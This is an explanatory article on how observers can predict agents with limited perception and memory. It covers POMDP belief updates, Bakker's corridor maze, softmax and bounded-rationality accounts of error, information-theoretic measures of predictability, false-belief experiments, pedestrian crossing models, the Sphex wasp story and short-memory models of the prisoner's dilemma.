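# Predicting agents with limited perception and memory: Bayesian and learned models

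## What a limited agent is and how predictability is measured

Economists, psychologists and engineers all build models to predict the behaviour of agents. An agent is anything that takes actions in response to what it perceives, whether a person, an animal or a program. The observer is the person or model making the prediction, and may know more or less about the world than the agent does. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021), a review of psychology written for engineers, distinguishes two tasks an observer can have. A forward model predicts an agent's behaviour from its beliefs and goals, while an inverse model infers the beliefs and goals from the behaviour.

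Every real agent sees only part of its surroundings, remembers only part of what it saw, and usually has to act before it can think everything through. A bounded agent is one whose behaviour is shaped by such limits. The limits can make an agent easier to predict, since it cannot respond to facts it never learned. They can also make it harder to predict, and working out which limits have which effect requires some definitions and a measure of predictability.

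### A corridor with a sign at one end

A small maze can introduce the vocabulary. An agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a sign points left or right with equal probability. It walks to a T-junction at the far end and must turn the way the sign pointed. The sign is visible only from the starting square. Bakker introduced the task in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* as a test that required memory but was otherwise easy. At each step, his agents saw three binary digits, which were 011 or 110 at the start, depending on where the goal was, 101 in the corridor, and 010 at the junction. They earned 4 points for a correct turn and lost 0.1 for a wrong one. Researchers still use the maze. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a version with explicit "turn left" and "turn right" cues, in which the agent walks through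 a series of corridors and only the latest cue matters.

Researchers usually model such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent acts for reward without seeing the whole state of the world. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by its possible states, actions and observations, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward for each action in each state, and an observation function, which determines which part of the state the agent perceives. The observation function can involve chance, as with a robot that sometimes mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction.

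In the corridor, a state is a position together with the side the sign pointed to, so each square has a left version and a right version. The task is difficult only because the observation function returns different digits for the two versions of the starting square but the same digits for the two versions of every other square.

A belief is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to the possible states. An agent that reasons perfectly updates its belief $b$ after each action $a$ and new observation $o'$ by Bayes' rule:

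$$b'(s') \propto O(o' \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Here $T$ gives the probability that the action leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O$ is the observation function. The agent uses $T$ to predict its new state from its old belief, weights each possible state by how likely the current observation is in that state, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In the corridor, the sign changes the belief from 50/50 to certainty. Every later square looks the same in both versions, so nothing the agent sees on the way changes the belief again.

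Kaelbling and colleagues give an example where the update does more. Four cells stand in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. An agent that tries to step east moves east with probability 0.9 and west with probability 0.1, but stays put if a wall is in the way. Suppose the agent starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of the three plain cells, then steps east and does not see the goal. It should now assign probability 0.10 to the first cell and 0.45 each to the second and fourth. After another step east, the probability of the fourth cell rises to 0.74, largely because the agent still has not seen the goal.

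An agent's memory state is whatever it carries from one moment to the next and can act on. To use a belief later, the agent has to keep it in memory. A full belief takes a lot of memory, but the corridor requires only a single bit recording which way the sign pointed. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out the least memory that an imitator needs to reproduce an expert's behaviour. Their analysis covers waiting periods like the one in the corridor, when the imitator's next action does not depend on any cue but it must remember the cue for a later decision. They also warn that a robot can store a cue outside its internal memory, in its own pose. For example, an agent that walks along the left wall whenever the sign said "left" could do without any internal record.

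An agent can also have enough memory to store the bit and still fail to use it. Bakker compared three learning systems on corridors between 5 and 70 squares long, with ten runs at each length. A network of long short-term memory cells learned the task in every run up to length 50. A simpler system did worst of the three, although it had one memory bit that it could switch on and off, which is exactly the amount the task requires.

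The last term is the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation and memory state. The observer tries to learn this rule. An agent with no memory must act with the same probabilities wherever places look the same, so at the junction it turns left with some probability $p$ whichever way the sign pointed. It therefore chooses the correct direction half the time, whatever $p$ is.

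### Two accounts of imperfect behaviour

Suppose an observer watches an agent run the corridor many times, and the agent takes the wrong turn on one run in ten. Two common explanations for these errors lead to different predictions about what the agent would do if the maze changed.

One treats the agent as an ideal chooser with an unsteady hand. It knows which turn is better and usually takes it, but error creeps in, and creeps in more often when little is at stake. The standard formula is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann choice:

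$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(a'))}$$

$Q(a)$ is the reward the agent expects from action $a$, given its belief, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that reward affects its choice. At $\beta = 0$ the agent picks at random, and when $\beta$ is large it almost always takes the best action. With Bakker's rewards, the right turn is worth 4.1 points more than the wrong one, so an agent that knows the cue turns correctly about 98 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 69 per cent at $\beta = 0.2$. Bakker's agents chose by a rule of this type. He counted a run as a success once the agent turned correctly in over 80 per cent of cases. He noted that in practice the same agent would be right every time if it always took the action it valued most, so all of its remaining error at the junction came from the choice rule.

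The other account places the imperfection in the agent's limited information and computing capacity. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed replacing the all-knowing "economic man" of economics with a kind of rationality that fits "the access to information and the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms", an idea that became known as bounded rationality. Simon pointed out that part of what a modeller calls the environment may lie inside the organism. For example, limits on how fast an animal can run and how much it can compute both restrict its options. In another example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers come in one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before hearing the next, so the seller takes the first that is good enough. Simon called this satisficing. He also applied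 the idea to two chess positions, where looking eight moves ahead for each side would mean examining about $10^{24}$ legal variations. A search for clearly won positions, of the kind he thought players conduct, required examining fewer than a hundred.

"Bounded rationality" now covers a wide range of theories, some about how people decide and some about how they should (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*). The branch most useful for prediction defines the best choice as the best an agent can make within its limits. In *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) have the theorist specify an environment, a bounded machine and a measure of success, then ask which program for that machine would do best. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) similarly try to understand human thinking as the optimal use of limited computational resources.

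Ho and Griffiths explain that classical expected utility theory gives a prediction for any new situation, but people violate it. Psychologists responded with a long list of heuristics and biases, which fit the situations they came from but leave it unclear which heuristic people will use in a new one. A theory of best choice under known limits appeals to an observer because it could in principle be as general as expected utility theory and as accurate as the heuristics. It assumes, however, that the agent has had time to adapt. Lieder (2020) presents evidence that people in a new environment only gradually learn to make good use of their limited time and mental resources, so an observer should expect to predict them less accurately at first.

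In the corridor, the bounded account's prediction depends on the agent's limit. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated a variant in which the agent has to step aside into a room to see the object that marks the correct arm. The agent with perfect memory took the one step it needed, looked, and went straight to the correct arm. The agent with no memory learned to skip the room, walk to the junction and turn at random. Agents with patchy memory looked for longer or went back to check. An observer who models the agent as an ideal chooser with perfect memory and some random error would not expect it to skip the room consistently, because an agent that remembers the object benefits from looking first. An observer who knows that the agent will have forgotten the object by the next step would expect it to skip the room, because looking would not help it choose an arm.

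The two accounts are harder to tell apart when the observer has only an error rate. A softmax agent that always knows the cue errs on one run in ten if $\beta$ is about 0.54. So does an agent that always makes the best choice it can but misses the sign on one run in five and then has to guess. No number of recorded turns in the same maze will separate these two agents. But if the reward for a correct turn is doubled to 8, the softmax agent's error rate drops to about 1.3 per cent, because more depends on the choice, while the inattentive agent still errs on 10 per cent of runs. If a second sign is added halfway along instead, the softmax agent's error rate stays the same, because it already knew the cue. The inattentive agent's error rate falls to 2 per cent, provided its chance of missing the second sign is again one in five and independent of the first.

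Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that a model of another agent should explain why the agent acts as well as predict what it does. In this case, the explanation also keeps the predictions accurate when someone changes the maze.

Neither comparison is conclusive. The reward test assumes that the limit is fixed. If the agent can attend more closely by making more effort, it will do so when the stakes are higher, and its errors will fall as the reward rises, just as the softmax agent's do. The two accounts can also both apply to the same agent. Zhu and colleagues compute the agent's belief from its faulty memory and then pass the resulting values through a softmax, so their agents have both a real limit and some random error.

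A more general worry about the bounded account is that its assumption of optimality goes untested. When a prediction fails, proponents such as Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) openly keep that assumption and revise the theory of the limits. This is a legitimate way to do research, but it leaves an observer with a lot of freedom, since some set of limits will make almost any behaviour look optimal after the fact. The account is most useful when the observer has independent evidence about the limit, or estimates it from one set of runs and then predicts another.

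### Scoring a prediction in bits

Log loss is a score for comparing observers. It penalizes each prediction by minus the logarithm of the probability the observer gave to what then happened. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is in bits. An observer who gave the actual turn a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.15 bits. The penalty is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, 3.3 bits at 0.1, and infinite at 0.

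Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome, also in bits:

$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a)$$

It is zero when the outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin. Entropy is also the lowest average log loss that an observer can achieve with nothing to go on but the true probabilities. An observer whose probabilities $q$ differ from the true ones $p$ pays extra:

$$\text{average log loss} = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

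The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far off the observer's probabilities are, and it vanishes only when they are exactly right. (Li and colleagues use the same split for the penalty that keeps their imitator's memory small.)

Suppose an agent turns left on nine runs out of ten. The entropy of its choice is 0.47 bits, which is also the average log loss of an observer who gives left a probability of 90 per cent. An observer who gives it 50 per cent has an average loss of 1 bit, and one who gives it 99 per cent has an average loss of 0.68 bits. The 90 and 99 per cent observers would make the same single guess on every run, so log loss reflects overconfidence that a count of correct guesses would miss. A high log loss alone doesn't show whether the agent or the observer's model is the cause, because a loss of 1 bit may come from an agent as random as a coin toss or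 from a bad model of a fairly regular agent.

The remaining quantity connects the agent to the world. Write $S$ for the state of the world and $A$ for the action. $H(A \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the action that remains, on average, for someone who knows the state. Mutual information, $I(A;S)$, is the number of bits that knowing the state removes from the uncertainty about the action. Formally it is the average of

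$$\log_2 \frac{p(a,s)}{p(a)\,p(s)}$$

over all pairs of action and state. Since $p(a,s) = p(s)\,p(a \mid s)$, the fraction reduces to $p(a \mid s)/p(a)$, and its average logarithm is $H(A) - H(A \mid S)$. Rearranged:

$$H(A) = I(A;S) + H(A \mid S)$$

All the variety in an agent's behaviour is therefore either variety that tracks the world or variety that does not.

Mutual information can also be measured inside the agent. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained neural networks on versions of Bakker's maze and on a hill-walking task, and estimated the mutual information between each network's memory state and the belief that a perfect reasoner would hold. During training, this mutual information rose for the parts of the belief that mattered to the reward and fell for the rest. An observer may thus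 have grounds to describe an agent in terms of beliefs even when, as here, nobody programmed it to keep any.

### Three agents and a coin

The identity is easiest to see without the corridor. The world tosses a fair coin, and an agent must go left or right. One agent sees the coin and goes left for heads and right for tails. The second is blind and always goes left. The third is also blind and chooses by tossing its own coin. Two observers know all three policies, but only one of them sees the world's coin.

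| Agent | $H(A) = I(A;S) + H(A \mid S)$ | Uncertainty of an observer who does not see the world's coin | Uncertainty of an observer who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the coin | 1 = 1 + 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Blind, always goes left | 0 = 0 + 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Blind, tosses its own coin | 1 = 0 + 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

One observer can predict the copier perfectly, while the other can do no better than chance at guessing which of two options it will choose. The copier is the same in both cells of the table, so an agent's predictability is defined only relative to an observer.

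The 1 bit of uncertainty in the bottom row depends on what the modeller counts as part of the world. $H(A \mid S)$ measures the variation in the agent's actions that the state of the world does not account for. A third observer who could also see the agent's private coin would have no uncertainty left. Simon's remark about the skin applies here as well.

The same is true of the two corridor agents that err on one run in ten. Both split as 1 = 0.53 + 0.47, so an observer who knows where the sign pointed has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about either agent. If the observer also knows whether the agent saw the sign, the uncertainty about the inattentive agent falls to 0.2 bits, because its choice is uncertain only on runs where it missed the sign. The uncertainty about the softmax agent stays at 0.47 bits because it never misses the sign.

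The losses in the table are for observers who know the policies. If a blind agent always goes the same way and the observer doesn't know which way that is, the observer's loss is 1 bit on the first run and zero on every later run, even though the agent's policy was completely regular from the start. Averaging can have the opposite effect and make an agent look more predictable than it is at the choice that matters. In a corridor of ten squares, the agent walks forward ten times and turns once. An observer who never saw the sign can be certain of every step forward but can only guess the turn, for a loss of 1 bit. Averaged over all eleven actions, that loss is only 0.09 bits per action.

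Both blind agents in the table have the same limit, but they are at opposite ends of the scale. Blindness guarantees that $I(A;S)$ is zero, but $H(A \mid S)$ can still be anything from zero to one bit. Assuming that the agent maximizes its expected reward doesn't narrow this range, because with Bakker's rewards a blind agent expects 1.95 points whether it goes left, goes right or tosses a coin. The softmax formula splits such a tie evenly, whereas an agent with a habit of going left would go left every time and expect the same reward.

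A limit can give an agent a reason to act randomly. Kaelbling and colleagues note that an agent without memory tends to get stuck in loops if it always does the same thing in places that look the same, and that adding randomness to its choices can get it somewhat better results. This randomness also makes the agent harder for an observer to predict.

So a limited agent is not necessarily predictable. Simon made a similar point about economics in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978). He remarked that assuming perfect rationality lets a theorist forecast behaviour without observing it, because the environment together with that assumption "fully determines the behavior". Theories of bounded rationality are not this simple. An observer who sees the coin and knows the rewards can predict a perfectly rational agent without having met it. To predict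 the house seller's sale price, an observer needs to know the seller's threshold and the order in which the buyers came, as well as their offers.

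## Predicting from what an agent can perceive

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll described an agent with very limited senses in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934). A female tick climbs a bush and waits at the tip of a twig for a mammal to pass. She has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her climb. According to Uexküll, she then responds to three cues. The smell of butyric acid from a mammal's skin makes her let go of the twig, contact with hair makes her crawl, and warmth makes her bore into the skin and drink. She has no sense of taste, so she will drink any liquid at the right temperature.

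An observer who knows these rules can predict what the tick will do when a deer walks underneath, but can't predict from the tick alone when she will let go, because that depends on when a deer comes. The wait can be long. Uexküll reported that ticks at an institute in Rostock were still alive after 18 years without a meal.

Simon used an ant to make a similar point in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). As the ant heads home across a beach, it turns aside for each pebble and ridge it meets. Its path looks complicated, but Simon argued that most of the complexity comes from the beach. Someone with a few rules and a map of the beach could trace much of the path, but without the map they could predict little more than its general direction.

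Like the agent that copies the world's coin, both animals are predictable only to an observer who knows their surroundings.

### Why an unseen change cannot alter the next action

The tick example suggests a general procedure. The observer lists what the agent can sense, then groups states of the world that the agent's senses cannot distinguish. If the agent's memory state is also the same, the observer predicts the same action probabilities for every state in the group.

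The justification is that the world can influence an action only through what the agent perceives now and what it has kept from before. Zhu and colleagues build their simulated agents as a chain of this kind, which runs from the state of the world through an observation, a memory and a belief to an action. With $s$ for the state, $o$ for the observation, $m$ for the memory state and $\pi$ for the policy:

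$$P(a \mid s, o, m) = \pi(a \mid o, m)$$

The state appears only on the left side of the equation. Once the observer knows $o$ and $m$, learning the state doesn't improve the prediction, which statisticians call conditional independence. So a change to the world that doesn't affect $o$ or $m$ doesn't change the probabilities for the next action either.

Predictions must also account for what the agent remembers. In Bakker's corridor, the two versions of the junction look the same, but the side the reward is on still predicts the turn because the agent remembers the sign. If an experimenter moves the reward to the other side after the agent has left the starting square, the agent's view and memory stay the same, so it turns the way the sign pointed and misses the reward.

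Grouping states by view leaves the observer with much less to learn. A corridor with ten steps to the junction has 22 states, counting both versions of every square, but only four views. For an agent without memory, the observer has to learn four sets of action probabilities instead of 22. One bit of memory raises that to at most eight.

There is also a limit on how closely an agent's behaviour can track the world. For a given memory state, the action cannot carry more information about the state than the observation does:

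$$I(A;S \mid M) \le I(O;S \mid M)$$

If a waiting tick can sense only whether butyric acid is present, its next action can reflect at most one bit of information about its surroundings. Poor perception makes an agent simpler in this sense, but, as with the blind agents and the coin, it doesn't limit the agent's own randomness.

This argument applies only to the next action. A change the agent has not seen can still affect the result of that action, and therefore what the agent sees next. The agent at the junction will notice that the reward is missing, and may then behave differently.

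### The false-belief test

Psychologists use a task with this structure to find out whether children can predict what someone will do when that person lacks information the children have. Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, told children aged three to nine a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a cupboard and leaves. While he is out, his mother moves the chocolate to a different cupboard. Maxi comes back wanting it, and the children have to say where he will look.

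The procedure answers the question by comparing a world where the mother moved the chocolate with one where she left it alone. Maxi, standing outside two closed cupboards, sees the same thing and has the same memory in both worlds, so he will do the same thing in both. When the chocolate hasn't been moved, he goes to the cupboard where he left it, so he also goes there when it has been moved.

Wimmer and Perner gave each child two stories of this type. None of the three- to four-year-olds answered both correctly, compared with 57 per cent of the four- to six-year-olds and 86 per cent of the six- to nine-year-olds. The typical mistake is to name the place where the chocolate really is, so the child is predicting Maxi's action from the child's own observations. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) later combined 178 studies of false-belief tasks and found the same change with age, though the age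 at which it happened depended on the country and on details of the task. Machine-learning researchers have since built a gridworld version of the task to test trained predictors.

Apes cannot answer questions about a story, so Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, recorded where chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked while watching short films. In one film, a man sees a character in an ape costume hide a stone in one of two boxes. While the man is away, the character removes the stone. When the man returns and approaches the boxes, an ape that expects him to act on what he last saw should look first at the box where he thinks the stone is. With the stone in neither box, an ape that simply looked at its real location would have had no reason to favour either one. Of the 22 apes that looked at one of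 the boxes in time, 17 looked first at the box where the man would think the stone was. In a similar film with two haystacks, 20 out of 30 looked first at the expected haystack, a result that chance could more easily explain.

Heyes (2017), in *Apes submentalise*, objected that simple features of the films, such as colours and movements, might have drawn the apes' eyes to the right place. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) tested this objection by first letting apes try out a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. For some apes it was opaque, while others found that they could see through it up close. All the apes then watched the same film, in which an actor stood behind such a barrier while the object moved. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque looked to where the actor had last seen the object. Since both groups saw the same film, its colours and movements can't explain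 the difference. The apes seem to have used their own experience of the barrier to work out what the actor could see, which is the first step of the procedure.

These results do not settle whether apes represent other individuals' beliefs. An ape could pass by using a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them", and the argument about Maxi's two worlds did not involve his beliefs either. Townrow and Krupenye (2025) hid treats under cups in front of three bonobos. The bonobos pointed to the right cup sooner and more often when their human partner had not seen the treat being hidden. This is evidence that they track what someone has not seen, which is less demanding than predicting where a mistaken person will look.

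### Deriving behaviour from the limits of vision

Grouping shows which situations should produce the same behaviour, but the observer still has to work out what that behaviour is. With Maxi, common sense was enough. For less obvious cases, researchers can use the bounded account to compute the best policy possible with the agent's senses.

Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations*, did this for pedestrians. Their data came from an earlier experiment in which 20 people wore virtual-reality headsets and stood at a zebra crossing while a car approached at 6.9 or 13.9 metres per second. The car started 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9 seconds away, and participants pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Each person faced every combination of speed and time gap once, for 120 trials in all.

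The modelled pedestrian judges the car's distance from how far below the horizon it appears, with a random error in the angle. If $h$ is the pedestrian's eye height, $d$ the distance to the car and $\sigma_v$ the typical error in the angle, the typical error in distance for a car some way down the road is about

$$\sigma_x = d\left(1 - \frac{h}{d\,\tan(\arctan(h/d) + \sigma_v)}\right)$$

Distant cars appear close to the horizon, where a small error in the perceived angle below it causes a large error in estimated distance. With an eye height of 1.6 metres and an angular error of 0.01 radians (about half a degree), the distance error is about 5 metres for a car 32 metres away and 18 metres for one 64 metres away. The pedestrian combines successive glimpses by Bayesian updating. It learns when to cross by trial and error in simulation, with a reward for crossing, an equal penalty for a collision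 and a small penalty for waiting.

A version of the model with perfect vision crossed immediately at all three time gaps, which people did not do. The version with noisy vision accepted longer gaps more often, as people do. It was also more likely to cross in front of the faster car when the time gap was the same, as people are. Wang and colleagues argue that this pattern is a rational response to imperfect vision, whereas psychologists had attributed it to a bias in judging arrival times. At the start of a trial, the model's estimates of arrival time were more spread out for the slower car, so more caution made sense.

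This explanation needs care because the formula for distance errors implies more uncertainty about the faster car. At a gap of 4.6 seconds, the example errors above come to about 0.8 seconds of travel for the slower car and 1.3 seconds for the faster one. The extra uncertainty about the slower car probably comes from how the model treats speed. Its first estimate of speed has the same typical error in metres per second for every car, which is a larger fraction of a low speed than of a high one. If so, the result depends on an assumption about how well people judge speed at first glance, which the experiment did not measure.

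The model fitted better when each participant had a separate level of visual noise. Its Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, was 57 with individual noise levels and 113 with a shared one (lower is better). The model still tended to cross sooner than people did, and it sometimes crossed in the 2.3-second gap, which people almost never did.

*Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to 280 trials from the same experiment, including ones where the car braked to let the pedestrian cross. It also gave the modelled pedestrian a dislike of looming, the rapid growth in apparent size of something about to arrive. The average error in predicted crossing times was 2.90 seconds with neither visual noise nor the dislike of looming, 1.30 with noise alone, 0.94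 with the dislike of looming alone and 0.34 with both. Noise alone did not reproduce people's tendency to cross earlier when a car stops further away. The dislike of looming is a preference, so in this case the limits of vision were not enough to predict the behaviour.

The evidence for individual differences also weakened. Using the same two parameter values for everybody raised the average error only from 0.34 to 0.36 seconds, and the Akaike score improved from 1,146 to 1,098 because the shared version had 2 parameters instead of 40. Increasing the visual noise in the full model made simulated pedestrians cross slightly sooner on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian who sees poorly can't time the crossing well enough to avoid looming, and so gains less by waiting. Worse eyesight therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent more cautious.

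Pedestrians in a headset cannot affect the car, but real drivers respond to pedestrians. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) trained a simulated pedestrian and driver together and compared them with 34 real encounters at a zebra crossing in Leeds. Some versions of the model had visual limits, some had motor limits such as the effort of changing walking speed, and one had both. The researchers also trained a network to copy the recorded actions directly.

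| Model | Average distance from the real path (m) | Distance at the end of the path (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | 5.92 | 11.54 |
| No limits | 5.17 | 11.79 |
| Visual limits only | 4.60 | 11.36 |
| Motor limits only | 5.61 | 9.41 |
| Both | 2.87 | 5.41 |

Adding both limits roughly halved the errors, but the average error of nearly 3 metres is still large for a road crossing. In encounters where the real car had gone first, the full model usually had the pedestrian go first. Wang and colleagues fitted and tested the models on the same 34 encounters, so the comparison shows which assumptions help to describe these people but is weaker evidence of how well the model would predict new ones. The poor result for direct copying is still informative, because that network was tested on the same encounters it was trained on.

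Eye movements offer another test of the approach. *An adaptive model of gaze-based selection* (Chen, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) models how people select an item on a screen by holding their gaze on it. A simulated user with the limits of human vision and eye control learns the best sequence of eye movements. The model reproduced known effects of target size and distance, and it predicts how many times the eyes will stop and how long the selection will take. *Gazing at Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to a richer task, in which people search an image for items of different value. Its model has sharp vision only at the centre of its gaze and learns by reinforcement where to look and which items to collect. It outperformed every alternative it was compared with.

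### Where the procedure goes wrong

**Noise the observer cannot see.** An observer usually knows where the car is and does not know where the pedestrian thinks it is. The best available prediction then averages over the possible observations:

$$P(a \mid s, m) = \sum_o O(o \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid o, m)$$

The grouping changes as well. Two states now belong in the same group only if they give every observation the same probability. An agent that follows a strict rule can look random when its perception is noisy. Suppose a pedestrian always crosses if the car seems at least 4 seconds away, and the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 second. When the car is actually 4 seconds away, the pedestrian crosses half the time, and the observer's uncertainty is 1 bit. At 6 seconds, the pedestrian crosses 98 per cent of the time, and the uncertainty falls to 0.16 bits.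 So sensory noise hurts prediction mainly when the situation is near the agent's decision threshold. Later actions sometimes reveal what the agent saw, but too late to help predict the current action.

**Agents that move to see more.** A pedestrian is looking straight ahead while a car comes up from behind. The road would look the same to the pedestrian without the car, so the car doesn't affect the chance that they turn to check. After turning, they can see whether a car is there and may act differently if it is. The unseen-change argument therefore holds for the turn but not for the action that follows. To forecast several steps, an observer has to predict where the agent will look, work out what it will see there, and regroup the states each time.

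Where an agent looks can depend on its motor limits as well as its visual ones. The simulated pedestrians in Leeds could freely choose where to look. Those with both visual and motor limits tended to look towards the approaching car, while those with only visual limits looked more towards the middle. Wang and colleagues attribute this to walking effort. A pedestrian who can speed up without effort gets across before the car poses a danger, and so has little reason to watch it. In real life, looking can also take effort, which gives an agent a reason not to look.

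An observer can mispredict an agent by misjudging what it can sense. *Feynman's Maze-Running Story* traces an anecdote that the physicist Richard Feynman told in a 1974 speech. A researcher named Young wanted rats to find food by counting doors from wherever he released them, but they kept going to the door where the food had been before. He disguised the smells and appearance of the doors, assuming this made the positions indistinguishable. In Feynman's telling, the rats could still tell them apart by the sound of the floor, and they kept finding the old door until Young laid the corridor on sand.

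Overestimating what an agent can perceive does less damage than underestimating it. An observer who wrongly thinks an agent can tell two situations apart keeps separate records for them and eventually finds that the behaviour is the same in both. This wastes data, but the predictions end up right. An observer who merges situations that the agent does distinguish gets a single average that is wrong for each of them, and more data of the same kind won't correct it. The best check, which Young used, is to change something the agent supposedly cannot perceive and see whether its behaviour changes.

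In Uexküll's account, the tick uses warmth only after she has landed. Carr and Salgado (2019), in *Ticks home in on body heat*, found that two American species can detect a host's heat from a distance and walk towards it. Uexküll was describing a different species, so this does not refute him, but an observer who applied his three rules to these ticks would wrongly expect them to ignore a warm body out of reach.

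### The wasp that supposedly never learns

The digger wasp *Sphex* has for decades been the standard example of a mindless agent. She brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he moved one wasp's cricket forty times and that "her persistence vanquished mine". Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous among philosophers and cognitive scientists, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour.

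Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to the original reports and found that the evidence was mixed from the start. Fabre tried the test on another colony of the same species, and after a few attempts those wasps took the cricket straight inside. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American *Sphex* around 1900, and it stopped making the extra visit after four to seven repeats. The popular version comes from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. His probable source, a 1931 biology book, described the Peckhams' result directly after Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

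The most thorough test came from Jane Brockmann, who in 1985 reported moving the prey of 31 wasps to 15 different positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps went back inside alone all 15 times. Ten stopped repeating the visit and pulled the prey in, five stopped searching for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. An observer who predicted that a wasp would go back inside alone would have been right on most trials. But the 22 wasps in the first two groups split almost evenly, so predicting beforehand which of them would eventually pull the prey in was almost as hard as predicting a coin toss.

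The repeated visit may also be less pointless than it looks. Walter Teschner observed in 1959 that some wasps of a related genus go inside to turn round, because they need to come out head first to grab the prey. Brockmann thought repositioning the prey helped keep it from getting stuck in the entrance. An observer who sees only a useless inspection will probably mispredict the wasp when the burrow has a different shape.

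The Baerendses, who worked with a smaller species around 1940, got up to twenty repeats before a wasp changed her routine, and Keijzer does not claim that the wasps are very flexible. But the Baerendses' other experiments make it hard to treat these insects as machines that react only to what is in front of them. Each wasp looked after several nests at once. She inspected a nest, then adjusted the number of caterpillars she brought to it according to what she had found, sometimes as late as the next day. Between the inspection and the delivery, she could see nothing that indicated how many caterpillars that nest needed.

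## Predicting from what an agent can remember

An observer who had watched the digger wasp's earlier inspections could have predicted the number of deliveries she made, which would otherwise seem erratic. Memory makes more of the past relevant to what an agent does next. If the agent's memory is short, the observer can ignore events older than the agent can remember.

### Counting histories

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much work this saves. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, see what the other chose, and play again. In a common version, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each round has four possible outcomes, so ten rounds can go in $4^{10}$ ways, which is just over a million. If an agent could react differently to each of these histories, an observer would have to consider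 all of them to predict its eleventh move alone.

An agent that uses only the last $k$ rounds can face $4^k$ histories. A deterministic rule picks one of two moves for each history, so there are $2^{4^k}$ such rules, not counting the opening moves.

| Rounds remembered | Histories | Deterministic rules | Average appearances of each history in 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $2^4$ = 16 | 50 |
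| 2 | 16 | $2^{16}$ = 65,536 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 64 | $2^{64}$ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 3 |

The observer only needs to estimate, for each history, the probability that the agent cooperates next, rather than test the many rules counted in the third column one by one. That means estimating 4 probabilities for one round of memory and 64 for three, and it also works for agents that choose partly at random.

Two of the best-known rules require memory of only the last round. Tit for tat copies the opponent's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats the agent's own last move after a score of 3 or 5 and changes it after a score of 0 or 1. The two rules produce the same move after the agent cooperates and opposite moves after it defects, so an observer can't tell them apart until the agent has defected.

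A short window can also capture a rule that seems to need a long memory. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects forever. An opponent's defection a thousand rounds ago still determines the agent's move, but the agent has defected in every round since, so its own last move is enough to predict its next one. This resembles the robot that stores a cue in its pose.

In Bakker's corridor, by contrast, the agent stores a single bit, but the observer can't infer it from the last few steps. If the junction is ten steps from the sign, the observer needs a window of eleven observations to predict the turn. A better model for this agent has two memory states, one for each direction the sign can point, and a rule for moving between them.

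### Fitting a short-memory model

To fit a model to a record of play, the observer sets aside the later rounds for testing and, in the earlier ones, counts how often each action followed each history of the last $k$ rounds. The observer then converts these counts to probabilities and scores them by log loss on the later rounds. The observer usually starts with $k=0$, which uses only the overall frequency of each action, and raises $k$ for as long as this loss falls.

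The raw counts need a small correction. If the agent defected all three times a history came up, the counts give defection a probability of 1, and a single later cooperation would incur an infinite penalty. Adding one imaginary case of each action lowers the estimate from 3 out of 3 to 4 out of 5.

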